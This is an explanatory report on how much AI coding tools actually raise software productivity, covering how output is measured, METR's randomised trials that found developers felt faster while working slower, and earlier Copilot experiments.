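# AI coding tools: claimed and measured productivity, and the pressure to adopt them

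## What the productivity claims say and how software output is measured

AI coding tools are programs that use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to write, edit or test code at a developer's request. Developers adopted them quickly. In a 2025 survey by a Google research team, 90% of nearly 5,000 technology professionals used AI at work and more than 80% thought it had raised their productivity, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. It is much less clear how large the gain is and who benefits from it, partly because the best-known claims are about different quantities.

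Some claims are about time saved. Atlassian, which sells software for managing development projects, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in 2025 and reported that 68% of developers were saving more than ten hours a week with AI. In the company's next survey, the share fell to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). A Swiss account, Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), puts it at 25% and adds that 87% still agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster. The later sample was smaller, about 1,100 developers and 400 managers, so some of the drop may be due to differences in who answered. In both years, developers estimated the hours themselves.

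In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its typical engineer produced eight times as much finished code per day as in 2024. The company said this figure overstates the true productivity gain. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had gone viral by the next day.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn. The announcement, *Cloud Next '26* (2026), included one example of speed, a complicated code migration that went six times faster than engineers alone could have managed a year before. It gave no figure for how much more software Google was producing overall, and the share of code that AI writes can't be used to calculate one. If an engineer accepts a suggested line that she would have typed just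 as fast, the share goes up but she produces no more software. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes the same objection, that nobody knows how to convert the fraction of code that AI writes into a speed-up for engineers.

The fraction also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, a count that includes throwaway scripts and experiments. The company's figure for code that reaches the main product is "more than 80%". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites Google's number alongside a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents said that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their 2025 code.

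### From an issue to a release

Following one small change from start to finish helps explain why these figures can diverge. Suppose a company sells an invoicing program, and a German customer complains that it prints dates in the American order, so that 3 April looks like 4 March.

Someone at the company describes the fault in an *issue*, an entry in a shared list. The team agrees on what should happen and gives the issue to a developer. She starts a *branch*, a parallel version of the code where she can work without disturbing her colleagues, and changes twelve lines in two files. She saves the changes with a short label as a *commit*, then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add her changes to the main code. A colleague *reviews* it, notices that the reminder letters have the same fault, and asks her to fix those too. She adds a second commit, and he approves. The changes *merge* into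 the main code, which is stored with its full history in a *repository*. Two weeks later the company bundles the fix with forty others into a *release*, version 4.2. The customer has to install it before his invoices come out right.

Typing the twelve lines may have taken ten minutes. The rest of the time went on deciding, reading, checking and waiting. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) treat software production as a series of levels, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each level combines pieces from the one below and takes additional effort. A tool can therefore greatly speed up one level without speeding up the others.

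### Three generations of tools

The tools have moved up this ladder over four years, and a result about one generation may not hold for the next. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, launched Copilot in June 2022. It began as *autocomplete*, which suggests the next lines as the developer types. The developer in the example would write the first of her twelve lines and accept a suggestion for several of the others. She and her colleague would still do everything after the typing. Chatbots followed from November 2022, and at first developers had to do a good deal of copying and pasting between windows.

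*Synchronous agents* arrived in early 2025, among them Anthropic's Claude Code, released as a preview in February. The developer describes the date fault in a sentence or two, and the agent finds the right files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. She follows its work as it happens and approves the changes.

*Asynchronous agents*, which work unattended, came next. GitHub introduced its own on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and it works on a remote computer until it has a pull request ready for review. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can also work this way, so the same product can be synchronous or asynchronous depending on how large the task is and how closely anyone watches. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete helps only with writing lines, synchronous agents write code and files and give some help with commits and pull requests, and asynchronous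 agents produce the pull requests themselves. None of the three decides which projects to take on or when to release.

### What productivity is, and why its measures disagree

Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, defines software productivity as value produced divided by money spent. Shore argues that delivery speed is only one component of productivity, since a team can deliver the wrong thing quickly.

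A made-up example shows how much the result depends on the numerator of that fraction. A team costs €1 million a year and makes software worth €1.5 million, a ratio of 1.5. It buys AI tools for €100,000 and merges 30% more pull requests. If the extra changes are as valuable as the old ones, the software is worth €1.95 million and productivity rises by 18%. If the same number of extra changes are each worth a fifth as much as the old ones, the software is worth €1.59 million and productivity falls by about 4%.

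Productivity figures can also mislead when they leave out hours worked. Multitudes, a New Zealand company that analyses engineering work, followed more than 500 developers and found that they merged 27.2% more pull requests on average, while their commits outside normal hours rose by 19.6%, Scientific American reported. An employer who pays fixed salaries pays nothing extra for evening work, so the whole increase looks like a productivity gain. The gain per hour worked is smaller, but those two figures aren't enough to calculate it. It is also uncertain whether the AI tools caused either change.

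A steel mill can measure its output in tonnes, but software has no equivalent unit. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so developers almost never make the same thing twice. Shore considers the possible measures and rejects each one. Features and bugs vary in size. Story points, the scores many teams give to tasks to plan their work, are arbitrary. Missed deadlines mostly reflect how optimistic the estimates were. The remaining measures are partial, and each can change while the others stay the same.

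Lines of code are the easiest measure of output to count and probably the worst. An agent might fix the date fault in twelve lines or in eighty, and the customer could not tell the difference. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, gives this wordiness as one reason to discount a rise in lines. Another is that some of the code works but hardly anyone needed it. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool nobody would have written by hand, which draws all the dependencies between the tasks in a project.

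Commit counts depend on how often developers choose to save their work. One developer may commit ten times a day and another once, and an agent may commit after every step. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. That increase doesn't establish that the world was making fourteen times as much software. Pull request counts are slightly more reliable because somebody usually has to approve each request, but developers can submit the same work as one large request or five small ones.

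Task time, the hours from starting a piece of work to finishing it, comes closer to what people mean by speed. The much-quoted 55.8% gain from an early experiment with GitHub Copilot is based on task time. The measure is less useful when the tasks themselves change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how long contributions to OpenAI's Codex project would have taken without AI. It warned that such estimates are only an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Time saved on a task may also be lost to a longer wait for review.

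Releases are closer to the customer, but their number depends on the schedule. A team that ships every second Tuesday makes 26 releases a year whether each contains forty fixes or four. Revenue is closer still and matters most to a firm's owners, but it also depends on prices, advertising and competitors, and it may lag the work by years. Much software has no price, including most open-source projects and the systems that companies write for their own use.

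### Three meanings of "illusion"

People who call the productivity gains from AI coding an illusion can be making quite different claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

A claimed productivity gain may be a mistaken feeling. For example, a developer may believe that AI cut a date fix from an hour to forty minutes when it took seventy. Timing the work is enough to show that there was no gain at any stage.

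They may mean *lost output*. The developer is right that she produced more, but her pull requests pile up awaiting review or become features that no customer uses. To detect this, researchers have to track the code through review and release to customer use, and measure how much of the increase remains.

Or they may mean a *cancelled advantage*. The invoicing company now builds features in half the time, and customers like them, but its competitors have bought the same tools. No firm wins customers from the others, and every firm now pays for the tools. The software has improved, so the illusion is only the expectation of getting ahead.

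In that last case, there may still be a gain even though no firm keeps it. Suppose a company spends €80 a year to serve each customer and charges €100. AI cuts the cost to €70, rivals' costs fall as well, and competition pushes the price down to €90. The company still earns €20 per customer, but its revenue has dropped by a tenth. Each customer saves €10 a year, though an investor who looked only at the company's accounts might conclude that the tools did nothing. The outcome is worse when firms use the tools mainly to take customers from one another, which economists call *business stealing*. One firm's gain is then another's loss, and if customers get nothing better or cheaper, the spending on tools produces no overall benefit.

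### How researchers separate the tool from everything else

A company that merges more code after buying AI tools can't tell from that alone what the tools contributed, because it may have hired better people or dropped some pointless meetings in the same year. Comparing users with non-users inside one company is no more reliable, because the two groups may differ in other ways, a distortion researchers call a *selection effect*. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that engineers who used Codex merged about 70% more pull requests, at a time when more than 92% of its technical staff had adopted it. If the comparison was with colleagues who had not adopted it, they were a small and quite possibly unusual group.

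A *randomised trial* removes it by assigning AI use at random. Shore describes a version that a working team could run. Developers estimate how long each task will take before they know whether they may use AI on it. A random draw then allows AI for some tasks and forbids it for others, and afterwards the team compares actual with estimated times in each group. Because the draw is random, hard tasks and good developers should be spread about evenly between the groups. Both kinds of task alternate over the same weeks, so any other improvement in how the team works helps both.

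Chance also causes some error, which researchers express as a *confidence interval*. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa gives a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57 for the ratio of lines per task with AI allowed to lines per task without it. If METR reran the trial many times and computed the interval the same way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true ratio. This interval is wide because it is based on ten developers, but all of it is above 1. An interval that included 1 would leave open the possibility that AI had no effect on length.

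Trials are hard to run across whole companies, so many studies use a *before-and-after comparison with a control group*. If developers who adopt a tool go from 20 pull requests a month to 28, while similar developers who do not adopt it go from 20 to 23, the study credits the tool with five of the extra eight, since something else presumably accounts for the other three. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applies this method to 718 firms that took up AI tools at different dates. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is not the case if, for example, firms tend to adopt just as they are starting to grow.

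Developers who use no AI at all are also now hard to find, even among those with no official subscription. Demirer and colleagues therefore match each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Anything else that changed between the two years can affect the estimate, so as a check they run the same comparison on coding tools that contain no AI.

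## Why developers misjudge how much faster they are

Most claims about time saved with AI come from developers' own estimates. To check these estimates, researchers have to time the same work. METR collected estimates and timed the work between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The *perception gap* is the difference between the speed change developers report and the one researchers measure.

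METR measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025. Its follow-up later that year pointed towards a speed-up, though the data were unreliable.

### METR's early-2025 trial

The 16 participants were regular contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Paying a bonus for each finished task instead might have tempted them to split tasks up or lower their standards.

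Each developer listed real issues that needed fixing, preferably ones that would take two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each issue. When it was, developers could use any AI tool, or none if that seemed quicker. When it wasn't, they couldn't use generative AI but could still search the web. Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and a synchronous agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Because developers defined every task before the coin flip, using AI could not inflate the measured productivity by splitting the same work into more tasks.

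Developers reported their own active working time, from reading the issue to having a pull request ready to merge. This included making any changes the reviewer asked for, but not the days spent waiting for a review. They also recorded their screens. Where both were available, the reported times implied a slowdown of 24% and the length of the recordings implied 25%, so careless timekeeping doesn't explain the result.

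A simple comparison of averages would have been misleading, because the coin happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + error

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast is a measure of difficulty, and the coin flip can't have influenced it because developers made the forecast first. β is the average difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast, and e^β − 1 converts it into a percentage. The raw averages differed by 34%. After correcting for the forecast, tasks took 19% more time with AI allowed, and METR (2026) gives the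 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%.

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, or about 29 minutes on a task that takes two hours without it. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, or 24 minutes on the same task. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, offering them more money for more accurate predictions. Their predictions were further off than the developers'.

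| | Change in time | Time for the two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 143 minutes (interval: 122 to 167) |

Developers believed they had worked at 1.25 times their normal speed with AI, but they had worked at about 0.84 times. The gap between the perceived and actual change in task time was 39 percentage points, or 47 minutes on a task that takes two hours without AI.

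The developers misjudged how much time AI would save overall, but they were not bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts correlated reasonably well with the time tasks actually took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

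### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, using interviews, surveys, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. Splitting 246 tasks into groups leaves few in each, so they call this part of the work suggestive.

Familiarity with the code is one of the five factors. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert at, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone commits) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a project, said an agent could not possibly do better there. Developers who are familiar with the code also know things that nobody has written down, such as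 which odd old file a strange-looking line exists to handle. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place.

There is less evidence on large, old projects. Developers described agents that edited unrelated code, and the changes took time to find and undo. Earlier trials that found speed-ups had used small, new projects. But METR did not directly compare large projects with small ones, so this explanation relies on developers' comments and on comparing different studies.

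More direct evidence shows that the suggestions were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of what Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before throwing the result away and starting again by hand. Reviewers on these projects have high standards, so developers could not leave untidy code in place.

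The remaining cause is over-optimism. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who noticed it wasting time could have stopped using it, and on average they should have been no slower than without it. They kept using it because they believed it helped. This explains why the slowdown lasted, but not why the tools slowed them down. Heavy use may well slow developers down. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a separate field study, found that using either Copilot's in-code suggestions or its chat shortened tasks, but using both together saved no time, and very frequent prompting could cancel or reverse the savings. Quentin Anthony, one of METR's participants, advised developers to set firm limits on the time they spend with a model, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025).

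The evidence did not support some simpler explanations for the slowdown. Developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings METR checked. They mostly used the best models then available. Those who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it.

### Practice, sample size and scope

The most common objection is that the participants had too little practice. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor. He suggested that AI tools have a steep learning curve and that METR had measured people who were still learning. In support, he cited the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who got faster.

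Most of METR's data don't support the idea that developers were slower with AI because they lacked experience with Cursor. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. One developer with a lot of Cursor experience was faster with AI, but after publication a second participant told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI. Including both reduces the experienced group's estimated speed-up from about 25% to roughly zero.

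Nate Rush, one of the researchers, also replied to Willison. He said that earlier trials had found speed-ups among developers with no more practice than METR's, and that the expert forecasters had predicted large gains even though they knew how much experience the participants had. He added that long practice might make developers worse at working without AI, which would increase the measured speed-up even if the AI were no better. He conceded that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn and that the trial provided little evidence about them. That limitation leaves open how fast a practised user could become, but it doesn't change the finding that the developers in the trial couldn't tell they were slower.

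The sample of 16 people was also too small to represent all developers, and those who rely most on AI may have declined to take part because they would have had to work without it on half their tasks. A quarter of the participants were faster with AI. The interval starts at +2%, and it became somewhat wider when METR used a more cautious method that allows for chance in the choice of developers as well as in their tasks. It would not need to widen much to include zero.

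The evidence for the perception gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Even if tasks took only 2% longer with AI, developers who believed it saved them 20% would be wrong by 22 percentage points.

Developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, though a difference that size could be due to chance. Those who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. But Kwa's later analysis of ten developers found clearly longer code with AI, so part of the extra time may have produced something useful.

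### Why slow work can feel fast

The best-tested explanation is that AI reduces effort more than it reduces time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied American adults using 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or editing a text. One group of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and another 836 did them with a hidden timer running, randomly assigned to work with or without a chatbot. People predicted the unaided times accurately. With AI, tasks took almost a minute longer than predicted, and on average no less time than working alone. Yet people using AI rated the work as less effortful, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The gap between predicted and actual time was especially large on a logic puzzle, where people expected AI to save more than two minutes but it added nearly two,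 because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, reports three experiments with 2,691 participants. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, and on the easiest versions it added ten seconds. They expected another person's help to save only about eleven seconds, so the overestimate isn't just a general faith in delegating. Practice made people's judgement worse, at least within a single session. Participants who had to use AI on two tasks then chose it on 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they believed more strongly that it was faster.

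These findings don't transfer directly to programming. The tasks took less than five minutes and involved no coding, and the people who made the predictions were not the people who did the work. METR's developers were still wrong about their speed after many hours with the tools, but the experiments don't test judgements made in hindsight. Yu and colleagues showed that effort fell while time didn't, and suggested that this might be why people misjudge, but they didn't show directly that people mistake ease for speed. In the experiment where people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, perhaps because people turned to AI when a task looked hard.

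The evidence from programmers is similarly mixed. Some of METR's participants said working with AI took less effort, and one noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they got something from it besides speed. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), a programming experiment, the 14 people without AI reported more time pressure, effort and frustration than the 62 with it. The AI users correctly rated their own performance higher, since they completed more of the work, but they found the tasks slightly more mentally demanding.

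Other explanations are conjecture. One is that waiting for an agent feels easy, so developers don't count the time. METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. Developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and doing nothing visible. But waiting took up only about 4% of their time and reviewing and cleaning up AI code about 9%, or about 6 and 13 minutes of the 143-minute task. Forgetting both entirely would explain less than half of the 47-minute gap.

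Developers may also misjudge their speed because they notice code appearing on the screen more easily than the checking that follows. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared developers' usage data with their answers to statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." Surveys generally find that developers who accept more suggestions feel more productive, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study at Microsoft. This fits that explanation, but it would also happen if the accepted suggestions really helped.

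Finally, a developer who has just done a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. If she spends seventy minutes fixing the date fault with an agent and overestimates how long it would have taken by hand, she will overestimate how much time the agent saved. Yu and colleagues' participants predicted unaided times well, which is evidence against this explanation for small tasks. No one has tested it on a two-hour programming job, and METR's participants did each task only once.

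### Other comparisons of feelings with records

Several workplace studies have found weaker forms of the same pattern. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) report a Microsoft trial that gave Copilot to randomly chosen engineers who had not used it before and told a control group to carry on without AI. After three weeks, the Copilot users' average agreement that AI coding tools are useful had risen from 2.93 to 3.51 on a rating scale, and their liking for the tools from 2.72 to 3.61. Company records showed no statistically significant change in code written, pull requests or time spent coding.

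Opinions improved within three weeks without a visible change in output, but Copilot may still have produced a gain too small for the trial to detect. After dropouts, the two groups had 35 and 29 people. A quarter of the control group admitted to having tried AI, and a quarter of the Copilot group never used it. For the amount of code changed, the statistical *power* was 0.06, meaning that a study this size would detect an effect as large as the one observed only about 6 times in 100.

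Longer studies avoid the problem of short trials but give up random assignment. Over two years at NAV IT, a Norwegian public-sector IT organisation, researchers compared activity in 703 repositories with what developers said. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) reports that the developers felt more productive, but repository activity did not rise significantly.

In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of logs from JetBrains, which makes code editors. The logs covered 800 developers, half of them regular users of its AI assistant and half who had never used it. In a separate survey of 62 other developers, 82.3% said AI had made them more productive. The logs gave this some support. The number of characters typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month among AI users, against 75 among non-users.

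AI users' deletions also rose by 102 a month, against fewer than 8 for non-users. AI users returned to the editor from other windows increasingly often, while non-users did so less. Yet only a quarter of the people surveyed thought AI had made them switch context more. This mismatch isn't decisive, because the survey and the logs covered different people, and "context" in the survey meant tasks and trains of thought, whereas the logs recorded switches between windows. The AI users had also chosen the tool themselves, so AI may not have caused the differences between the groups. Still, the logs show extra work that developers could easily overlook when asked whether they are faster.

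*Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) found that teams using Copilot completed 59.1% more story points than before, while the number of lines they committed stayed flat. The paper interprets this as each line being worth more. But teams assign story points themselves, so the increase could partly reflect a change in how big tasks felt with AI, and the line counts can't show whether that happened.

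Developers sometimes underestimate the gain. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), freelancers with Copilot built a simple web server in 55.8% less time than those without it. They estimated that it had raised their productivity by only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). That paper attributes the difference from METR's result to the task, which was small, self-contained and the same for everyone. This may be right, but the trials also differed in participants, tools and dates.

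People can also overestimate a real gain. In Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), which did not involve coding, the AI tool saved administrators about 18 minutes at equal accuracy. They thought it had saved them more time than that, and 99% said it had made them more productive.

### What technical workers reported in 2026

By 2026 the tools were much better, and people claimed much larger gains from them. Between February and April, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of them, software engineers a quarter and other researchers a fifth, and most of the rest ran companies or managed teams. Half of respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three different questions about how much more value they produced yielded medians between 1.4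 and 2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher, because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with.

The answers were fairly consistent with one another. METR had worded two of its questions so that the answers should match, but they differed noticeably. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI, for example, should also say that AI accounted for about half its value. Respondents also put their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, which fell in the middle of METR's trial. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the respondents were different people and value isn't the same as speed. But it shows how readily people report a gain for a period when the one group METR had timed was working more slowly with AI.

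METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They may have known about the trial and corrected their estimates, perhaps too much. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or find it harder to switch to work where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff were closer to the truth, but the survey can't show which of these explanations are right.

METR then examined the seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their accounts didn't match what it thought agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge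 the last two. These seven extreme cases are weak evidence about the median respondent, but they show that a very large claim may have little visible work behind it.

The survey sample was not representative. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, while its staff and their networks replied far more often. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. About 70% of respondents were paid, with payments averaging $200.

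### What a self-report can show

Self-reports are good evidence of whether people like a tool and will keep using it, but liking a tool is not the same as saving time with it. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with Copilot, although about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied with Copilot but reported saving only about half an hour, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied. A company that estimated hours saved from satisfaction would be wrong about both groups.

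Developers can also give useful information about where AI helps. METR's participants, for example, picked out the tasks on which it would not slow them down. They are much less reliable on the size of the gain. No fixed discount will correct their estimates, because developers overestimated the gain by 39 percentage points in METR's trial and underestimated it by about 21 in Peng and colleagues' experiment. A manager who halved every reported saving, for example, would still have credited METR's developers with a gain they didn't have.

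Even an accurate estimate of time saved may be incomplete. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a November case study, technical staff estimated how many hours their own coding agents had saved or lost them. The estimates excluded time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material, as well as mental strain, which 31% said had increased because of agents and 51% said had decreased. If a developer saves an hour by sending a colleague a long, unchecked pull request, her estimate includes that hour, but the time her colleague loses may not be counted anywhere.

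*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a November 2026 review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, found that the reported effects were often positive but depended on what researchers measured and how they reported it.

Few studies have directly checked developers' self-reports about the newest tools. When METR published its survey, it knew of only one field experiment, its own from early 2025, that had compared developers' self-reports with trial measurements of the same quantity for the same people. Repeating that experiment has become harder because working time is no longer easy to record. Some developers in METR's follow-up struggled to say how long a task had taken because they had often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

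## What randomised trials of coding speed have found

Because developers misjudge their own speed, the stronger evidence comes from trials that assign AI at random and then time the work or count what people finish. There are few such trials, and the three best known ran between 2022 and 2024 with autocomplete or similar tools. They show what those tools did, but they are poor evidence of how fast a developer works with a 2026 agent. Trials of agents are smaller, and the largest of them ran into problems that would affect any experiment in which developers are asked to give up AI.

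### Autocomplete trials, 2022 to 2024

Peng and colleagues, three of whom worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, ran their experiment in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. They hired 95 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Most participants were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan, and they had six years' coding experience on average. Everyone wrote the same simple web server, a program that reads a request for a page and returns the right file or an error code. The researchers measured the time from when a developer opened the task to when the code first passed twelve automatic tests. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

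The 35 people who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% interval from 21% to 89%. The result is usually described as "55.8% faster", which is easy to misread as a 55.8% increase in speed. An increase of that size would cut the time by only 36%, whereas taking 55.8% less time means working at about 2.3 times the speed.

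These averages leave out ten people in the Copilot group and fifteen in the control group who never finished. If different sorts of people gave up in each group, the finishers may not be comparable. The gap is probably too large for this to explain, and it remained when the researchers dropped the four slowest people, all in the control group. They also showed the control group a one-minute video of Copilot and asked how much it would have helped. The average guess was 35%, the same as the Copilot users' estimate.

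*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that this one exercise produced the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature, and that every later study of a broader population has found a smaller gain.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), the largest of those studies, combines trials at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed American electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials themselves between September 2022 and December 2023 while deciding whether to buy Copilot. The analysis covers 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs, and its main measure is the number of pull requests each completed per week.

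At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails five months later. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. But if Copilot helped only the people who used it, the gain per user must have been larger. Averaged over those weeks, the share of developers using Copilot was about 18 percentage points higher in the group with access, so dividing 3.9% by 0.18 gives a gain of roughly 22% per user. Economists call this an *instrumental variable* estimate, and it assumes that the offer changed output only by getting people to use the tool.

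The division multiplies the uncertainty as well as the gain, so Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. Their preferred estimates were 27% more pull requests at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. Only the Microsoft result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The combined estimate was 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which implies a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's developers had been completing 0.86 pull requests a week, so a 27% rise would mean about one extra a month.

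Accenture abandoned a second trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The records of who used Copilot were missing, and a rough estimate gave 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, designed a more realistic version of Peng and colleagues' task. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 96 Google software engineers and randomly assigned half to use three of the company's own AI features. One suggested code as they typed, one adjusted code they pasted, and one edited selected code from a written instruction. Each engineer received an unfinished set of changes, with 474 lines across ten files, and had to extend it so that a made-up product would record its messages in Google's storage system. The engineers knew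 the company's tools but had not worked with this code before.

In the trial by Paradis and colleagues, engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI, they estimated the saving at about 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant, but the adjusted one was not. Participants spent anywhere from 4 to 271 minutes on the same task, and that much variation makes an average saving hard to measure with 96 people.

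### METR's late-2025 experiment

Agents improved quickly during 2025, so that August METR began a second experiment to see how much this had changed its earlier finding that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

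The 57 participants had a median of ten years' experience and worked on their own open-source projects, across 143 repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. As before, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers completed more than 800 tasks. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

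The returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

Some people nevertheless presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost, a misreading that Bowley (2026) set out to correct in *METR's developer productivity research*. The 18% comes from ten people and can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown, which was the average for all sixteen original participants, because the six who did not return may have differed from the ten who did. METR does think AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it bases that view mainly on conversations with participants and calls its own data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

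### The tasks and people missing from the data

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so with AI she finishes all ten in 7.25 hours, a saving of 27.5%. If she withholds those three from the trial because she can't face doing them by hand, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%, even if she times the remaining seven perfectly.

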